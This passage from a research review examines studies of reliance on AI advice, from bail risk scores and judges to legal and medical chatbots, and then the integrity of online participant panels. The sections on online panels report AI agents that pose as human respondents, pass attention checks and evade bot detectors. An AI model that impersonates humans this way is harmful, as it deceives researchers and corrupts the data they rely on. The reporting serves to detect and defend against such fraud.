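The score alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary bail than the judge's own decisions, with no clear reduction in releases followed by re-arrest. Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the score is less accurate than the judge, which is a little too strong for the sample as a whole. The judge was clearly better only if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by re-arrest. If the two errors are equally bad, the data do not show which is better. The score was not clearly better at any weighting from 0.01 to 100. Following Llama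 3, a language model given the same inputs as the score, would also have led to unnecessary bail more often than the judge's decisions.

The weak effect of showing judges the score is consistent with a research review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) in *Man and Machine*, which found that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Yet judges probably do have something to learn. Courthouse News reports an estimate by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20% of judges in New York City make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct.

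### When both paths matter

The Dane County analysis defines a correct decision by what a defendant would do if released, regardless of whether bail would change that. Imposing bail on someone who would commit a crime with or without it therefore counts as correct, even though bail wouldn't prevent the crime.

In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to account for both paths, using a trial of the same assessment with 9,855 first arrests in Utah. They distinguish four groups: people who would not offend whatever the judge decided, people who would offend only if the judge did not demand bail, people who would offend either way, and people who would offend only if the judge demanded bail. Nobody can observe which group a person belongs to, because each person gets only one decision.

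To estimate the overall value of the decisions, the researchers must also assume that, after adjusting for everything in their data, the judge's choice is unrelated to how a defendant would behave after either decision. This would be implausible in most courts. It is more plausible in Utah, where judges made these decisions from written files without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the files, including the police officers' sworn statements. The assumption could still fail, because judges could look up a defendant's criminal history online and the analysis relies on a statistical model to extract what matters from the officers' statements.

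The more harmful the researchers assumed bail to be, the more often decisions made with the score were rated better, because Utah's judges were harsher than the score recommended. They demanded bail against its recommendation in 52.7% of all cases when they did not see it and 46.1% when they did. In Dane County, the recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions. The assessment is the same everywhere, but each place uses its own formula to turn it into a recommendation, so a result from one court may not hold in another.

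### From bail to legal and medical advice

Competent lawyers can disagree for two reasons, and a panel should distinguish between them. They may be unsure how a court would rule, in which case each lawyer can give a probability and researchers can average the answers. Or they may agree on the odds but recommend different things because one gives more weight to the client's peace of mind and another to the money. Following either recommendation would then be reasonable. Researchers could ask each lawyer what they would advise and whether a competent colleague might give the chatbot's advice. A client who follows advice that most of the panel would not give, but nearly all consider defensible, has not over-relied on the chatbot. Leaving out every disputed question would remove many of the questions on which clients most need help, although it would make the study simpler.

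A client who decides not to sue never gets a verdict, so waiting for one does not avoid the problem. Randomisation could help here, as it did in Dane County. Suppose a legal charity gives half of its clients, chosen at random, access to a chatbot that advises them whether to sue. The number of clients who would win if they sued should be about the same in both halves. If 10 more clients sue and win in the half with the chatbot, then about 10 fewer in that half have given up a case they would have won.

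However, the assumption that the advice affects the outcome only through the decision whether to sue would be much harder to defend. A client can also use the chatbot to write the claim and prepare for the hearing, and may win a case that would otherwise have failed. To keep the assumption plausible, the charity would have to limit the chatbot to advising on whether to sue, and give both halves the same help afterwards.

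The same difficulty arises when a chatbot tells a man with chest pain to stay at home. It may also tell him to rest or list symptoms that should make him call an ambulance, and this advice could affect his recovery whether or not he decides to go to the hospital.

Medical researchers have one advantage, because a prompt test could show whether the man was having a heart attack when he asked, even if he then stayed at home. If 1,000 people stay at home, researchers could test a random 100 of them soon afterwards. Finding three heart attacks would suggest about 30 among all 1,000, although with so few tests the true number could easily be 10 or 80. The researchers would have to send those three people to hospital at once, and would still not know how the roughly 27 others would have fared there.

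## Anonymous online participants

In most experiments on AI advice, researchers don't know who took part, so they can't find participants to test them for a heart attack. Nearly all the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, mostly crowd workers from websites such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk).

### What a panel hides

Prolific runs a panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take part in paid studies. *The AI agent debate in online research*, by the company's chief executive (Bradley, 2026), puts the pool at more than 200,000 people. Members prove their identity and give details such as their age and job. A researcher posts a link to a study, sets the payment and chooses which members can see it, then approves or rejects each submission. MTurk is a more general market for small online tasks. Other companies are marketplaces that pass on respondents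 from several suppliers.

The researcher usually sees only a code number and a set of answers for each participant. Even if the recruitment company has checked a participant's passport, the researcher can't see whether she is really a nurse or has a chatbot open on her phone. The researcher also can't easily find out what she does with the advice afterwards. Luettgau and colleagues asked their participants weeks later whether they had followed it, but couldn't verify the answers.

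### Can software pose as a participant?

An anonymous online participant may be an AI agent. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes one that completed surveys while playing an invented person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, the questions researchers use to catch people who aren't reading. Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a human.

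In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that Westwood tested the agent only on surveys he gave it, and didn't show that an agent could hold an account on a panel and take part in study after study without the company noticing. They also complain that nobody can check the result because he withheld his code, although publishing it would have helped fraudsters. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

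*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a preprint from April 2026, looked for AI agents on online survey panels. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the researchers flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 from a thirteenth, MTurk. The preprint describes these as 13 samples from 10 platforms and gives a range of 11% to 16% for MTurk. The flagged responses were mostly poor and looked like the work of old-fashioned scripted bots. When the researchers ran real AI agents through the survey, the agents outperformed people on nearly every measure.

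Prolific funded this audit and made the detector, and the lead author works there. Westwood declined an invitation to collaborate, citing the company's financial stake and the fact that outsiders can't examine the detector. In testing, the detector flagged all 125 surveys that AI agents had completed and none of the 124 that people had. The 125 surveys came from only five agents, one of them Prolific's own, so the detector might do worse against an unfamiliar agent.

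The best independent evidence comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person, because a test that many real people fail can't show that an online respondent is a machine. Using the five best tests, they flagged 2.4% of the in-person participants and every commercial agent given simple instructions. They then flagged 6% of 200 respondents on Prolific, 9% to 20% on five other platforms, and 41% of 100 respondents on MTurk.

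The difference between Prolific and the in-person group is 3.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four points. Agents could therefore have made up anywhere from none to several per cent of the Prolific sample. The MTurk figure is much higher than the audit's, perhaps because the tests also catch people who paste in answers from elsewhere.

The cost of running AI agents may not keep them out of online panels for long. One expert who knew Zhang and colleagues' tests built an agent that escaped detection, but it cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026), however, agents built with free software completed a survey for no more than the cost of electricity. Each of the nine agents tested failed at least one check, but no single check reliably caught them all.

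Researchers can also mistake human participants for bots. Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues suspected bots in one of their own Prolific datasets because its response times showed unusual patterns (*Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, 2026). Chetverikov replied that such patterns don't imply bots (*Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, 2026). Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues accepted his point about their data but maintained that the danger was real (*Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, 2026).

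### Careless and dishonest people

Several researchers think people are a larger problem than bots. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Leib Litman describes video interviews with respondents whose answers had looked automated. They turned out to be real people, who often lived outside the country the study was meant for and spoke little English. Justin Sulik, a psychologist, expects 5% to 10% of online data to be junk, depending on the platform. Westwood agrees that the most common kind of fraud probably still comes from people rushing to get paid.

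The audit reached the same conclusion, finding that differences in human data quality between types of platform were several times larger than the effect of agents or of people using chatbots. Some of those who hold this view have an interest in it. Litman co-founded CloudResearch, which, like Prolific, sells access to vetted participants, and Sulik is one of the audit's authors. But Natalia Pinzón, who studies the integrity of survey data and had no part in the audit, told Retraction Watch that her research also points to human fraud as the bigger problem.

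### How often participants use chatbots

A real and attentive person may still ask a chatbot for the answers. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, measured this most directly by matching Prolific workers' ChatGPT histories with the times they were taking part in studies. Earlier researchers had to infer it. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked mainly for people who copied and pasted text, and *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (2026) compared people's keystrokes with the text they submitted. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports on a survey that asked people whether they did this.

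| Source | Data from | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | December 2022 to February 2026 | 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly | ChatGPT helped with 1% of 712,930 submissions |
| Xu and Malkin | July to August 2025 | 50 on Prolific, 49 on MTurk | 8% of people suspected on Prolific, 84% on MTurk |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | May to July 2025 | 928 on Prolific | About 9% of people had outside help, probably from AI |
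| Stanford Graduate School of Business | 2024 | Prolific workers | About a third had ever used AI on open-ended survey questions |

The rows measure different things. In Sehgal and colleagues' study, 68% of workers had used ChatGPT on a submission at least once, but most did so rarely, and 5% of workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Their 1% is an average over more than 127,000 studies, so the rate in any one study could be much higher. The average itself could be too low, because 76.5% of these workers regularly used other chatbots, whose histories the researchers didn't have. It could instead be too high, because people who use ChatGPT every week probably get more help from it than the average panel member.

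Two of their findings are a problem for research on AI advice. More than half of the assisted submissions were for fixed-format questions, such as multiple choice, so avoiding free-text questions offers little protection. ChatGPT use was also more common in studies that paid more. This is only an association, but if higher pay tempts people to look for help, a bonus for accuracy could make participants more likely to cheat as well as try harder.

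Asking participants whether they used AI won't reveal most AI use. None of Xu and Malkin's Prolific participants admitted to it, although the researchers suspected 8% of those who took the basic version of the survey. Researchers often miss it too. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), only 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers reported seeing AI-generated answers.

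### What hidden help does to the results

Many experiments compare people who have a chatbot with people who don't. Suppose people get 50% of questions right alone and 70% with the chatbot, a difference of 20 percentage points. If 30% of the no-AI group secretly use a chatbot and get its full benefit, that group will score

0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 70% = 56%,

and the difference will shrink to 14 points. In general, if a share *c* of the control group gets the full effect, researchers will see only 1 − *c* of the true difference. To have the same chance of detecting it, they need about 1 / (1 − *c*)² times as many participants, or roughly twice as many when *c* is 30%.

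A 30% rate of AI use is near the top of the published estimates, which range from 0% to 35% according to Sehgal and colleagues. Some of the higher estimates come from tasks where people are especially likely to use AI, such as summarising scientific text. At a rate of 9%, the difference would be 18.2 points, and at 1% it would be 19.8. People may also be more likely to consult a chatbot about a hard medical question than for the tasks in most studies, and the symptom study had no rule against the control group using one.

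Measures of reliance on the advice itself can be too high or too low. Suppose genuine participants follow 80% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice on two-option questions, and 10% of the sample is not genuine participants.

| The other 10% of the sample | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| More genuine participants | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| Agents that accept all advice | 82% | 46% | 36 points |
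| Careless people who choose at random | 77% | 41% | 36 points |
| People or agents that check every answer with an accurate chatbot | 82% | 36% | 46 points |

Agents that accept everything make people look more gullible than they are. Careless people barely change how often wrong advice is followed, but they shrink the gap between following right and wrong advice as much as the agents do, because they also respond to both in the same way. The problem in the last row may be the hardest to notice, since a researcher would conclude that people are good at spotting bad advice when a tenth of the sample was using a second AI system to spot it.

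A sequential design is also vulnerable to participants who secretly get their first answers from a chatbot similar to the one in the experiment, because those answers will often match the advice. The relative measures leave out cases of initial agreement, so this cheating reduces the number of cases left to analyze.

*Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) argues that researchers need to specify whether they are studying people alone or people with their usual tools. A patient at home can check a chatbot's advice with a second chatbot, so a study of what patients do should let participants do the same and record it. An experiment on whether people can recognise a wrong dose by themselves has to keep other tools out.

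### Claimed expertise, practised participants and dropout

Researchers can recruit doctors or lawyers by selecting panel members who report that profession, but false claims can easily outnumber true ones when the profession is rare. Suppose 100 of a panel's 10,000 members are nurses, and 2% of the other 9,900 falsely claim to be. A researcher who recruits everyone claiming to be a nurse gets 100 nurses and 198 impostors. If nurses follow an AI's recommendation of a wrong dose 20% of the time and everyone else does so 60% of the time, the researcher will find that "nurses" follow it 47% of the time.

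Anonymous online participants have a reason to claim professional experience they lack, because saying yes to screening questions qualifies them for more paid studies. A quiz on nursing would once have caught many people who falsely claimed to be nurses, but now they can ask a chatbot for the answers. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by recruiting radiologists mainly through the companies that employed them.

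Panel members may also have taken part in too much research. The 408 workers in Sehgal and colleagues' study averaged about 1,750 submissions each in just over three years, including some they didn't finish. People with that much practice may already know the bat-and-ball problem or expect researchers to plant wrong advice, so they might reject advice in an experiment that they would follow outside one. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, call one version of this "spillover", in which people behave differently because they expect AI to be involved, whether or not it is.

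Online participants can leave by closing a browser tab, and this biases a comparison if different kinds of people leave each group. Suppose a chatbot has no effect on scores, and each group of 100 contains 80 people who solve 55% of the problems and 20 who solve 30%. Both groups would average 50% if everyone stayed. If the 20 weaker people give up only when they have no chatbot, the no-AI group will average 55%, and the chatbot will seem to have lowered scores. Unequal exclusions, like those in Liu and colleagues' first experiment with fractions, can cause the same bias.

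Researchers can limit dropout during the comparison by setting a few practice problems before assigning people to groups, so that the least committed leave early. They should also report how many people left each group. Neither step solves the problem of low stakes, which may affect crowd workers more than professionals. Payment for accuracy changed the answers of Marcoccia and colleagues' online participants, but a bonus made no detectable difference to Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists.

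### Crowds compared with professionals and patients

Experiments that give crowd workers and professionals the same cases and advice would show how far results from one group apply to the other. Without them, researchers have to compare studies that used different tasks. In sequential designs, Schemmer and colleagues' Prolific participants switched to the AI's answer in about 29% of disagreements over hotel reviews, while Fogliato and colleagues' veterinary radiologists changed about 5% of the diagnoses on which they disagreed with the AI. This might suggest that professionals are harder to sway.

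Other evidence suggests that experts don't always rely on AI less than crowd workers do. In the mammogram experiment, even the most experienced radiologists were far less accurate when the suggestions were wrong. The radiologists in Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' hospital study came to accept nearly nine in ten of the AI's positive results. Professionals therefore vary at least as much among themselves as they differ from crowds, so researchers can't correct a result from crowd workers by assuming that experts would rely on AI less.

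There is less evidence on patients. The AMIE trial had real patients and better results than the symptom study, but the two studies also differed in other ways, so the better results can't be attributed to the participants. Patients can describe pain they feel, and fear may change how they respond to advice.

Zhang and colleagues compared online and in-person participants more directly, though on a question of opinion. They asked people how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 in person. After they removed everyone who had failed a detection test, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, which was not detectably different from the in-person average. Much of the original difference was probably due to respondents who should not have been in the sample. Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, also compared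 online participants with people in a laboratory, and found high-quality data on some platforms but not others.

### Remedies and their costs

Choosing a better panel is the simplest remedy, and it may save money. Bradley reports that one respondent of acceptable quality cost $8.26 on panels that recruit their own members and $74.43 on marketplaces, because researchers had to discard so many of the marketplaces' cheaper responses. These figures come from the audit his company funded. CloudResearch requires members of its own panel to show government identification and match it with a selfie, which makes it harder to run many fake accounts, but someone who has proved their identity can still ask a chatbot for the answers.

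Celebi and colleagues suggest recruiting in two stages: a short first study open to many people, then a main study only for those who gave good answers in the first. This adds a round of payments. In reliance research, it also risks selecting unusually careful people, who may follow wrong advice less often than the public would. Researchers should at least use one kind of task to select people and a different kind to measure reliance.

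Asking people not to use AI takes little effort. When Xu and Malkin did so on Prolific, the share of suspected users fell from 8% to zero, but with 50 people in each group, the drop could have been due to chance. Blocking copy and paste on MTurk worked less well. Fewer people seemed to use chatbots, but 29% of responses were useless, such as "yes" to an open question. A ban also needs some consequence for breaking it. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, researchers paid for all 60 reviewed submissions in which people had used ChatGPT despite an explicit ban.

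Activity records, such as keystrokes and switches between windows, can catch some participants who use AI to answer. However, they raise privacy concerns, miss a chatbot on a second device, and can lead researchers to exclude honest people. Prolific reports that its check for AI-written answers wrongly flags 0.6% of genuine ones and that 98.7% of the answers it flags involve AI. The second figure depends on how common AI use was in the test. If only 10 of 1,000 participants use AI and the check catches them all, it will also flag about six honest people, so only about 63% of those it flags will have used AI. Reporting the results both with and without the flagged participants is safer.

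Researchers can be much more certain if they watch people take part, in a laboratory or over video. Rilla and colleagues consider live supervised sessions the strongest form of verification but warn that they take a lot of staff time. Half-hour one-to-one sessions with 600 people would take 300 hours. People may also check advice more carefully when someone is watching, so supervision could make over-reliance look rarer than it is. Xu and Malkin suggest options that take less staff time, including screen recording and the locked browsers that universities use for exams, though neither would reveal a phone on the desk.

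Clinics and legal advice centres can provide participants who have real problems, known identities and records of what happened next. The main drawback is that recruitment takes longer and yields fewer people. Researchers need about 350 people in each group, if each person gives one answer, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 30% in how often people follow wrong advice. The AMIE trial had 100 patients in total. People at a clinic have also already decided to seek help, so they can't represent those whom a chatbot persuades to stay at home.

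Recruiting patients through an open link cannot replace recruiting them at a clinic. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey that researchers shared through professional networks and social media, expecting about 60 responses. They had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the number jumped to 2,334, and they suspected that AI had generated most of the responses.

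Repeating a study on a second panel is affordable and can show whether a result depends on one company's members, but it can't reveal a problem that both panels share, such as participants who rush and have nothing at stake. The same money might be better spent on a large experiment on one good panel and a small supervised experiment with the same cases and advice. If the supervised participants, who had no chatbot, did much worse than those online, one likely explanation would be that the online participants secretly used one.

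Researchers who can't rule out hidden help can still calculate how much it could change their results. If the measured benefit of a chatbot is 14 points and up to 30% of the control group might have used one and gained its full benefit, the true benefit is between 14 and 20 points, ignoring sampling error. This correction needs no new data, but it requires a believable upper limit on secret use, and measured rates range from 1% of submissions on Prolific to 84% of people on MTurk.
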